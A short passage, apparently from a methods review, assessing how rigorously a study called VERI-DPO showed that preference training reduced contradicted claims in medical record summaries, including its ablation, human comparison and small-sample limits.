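VERI-DPO comes closest to this standard. Liu and colleagues report claim counts, results from a second judge and a blinded human comparison. They also compared rules for building pairs, including one that used random pairs, with three runs for each version. To test whether the rejected summaries were needed, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen summaries alone. By GPT-4o's count, this reduced contradicted claims from 11.6% to 10.0%, while DPO reduced them to 6.4%. Human evaluators preferred the DPO-trained model 47 times to 20 for preserving medically important information, so its summaries did not seem to become more accurate by leaving things out.

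The main test covered only 20 patients. For the 1,000 newer records, the team chose the patients, prompts and analysis before looking at any results, but these records come from the same hospital system as the training data. The share of summaries with at least one contradicted claim fell from 58.5% to 54.4%, as counted by GPT-4o.
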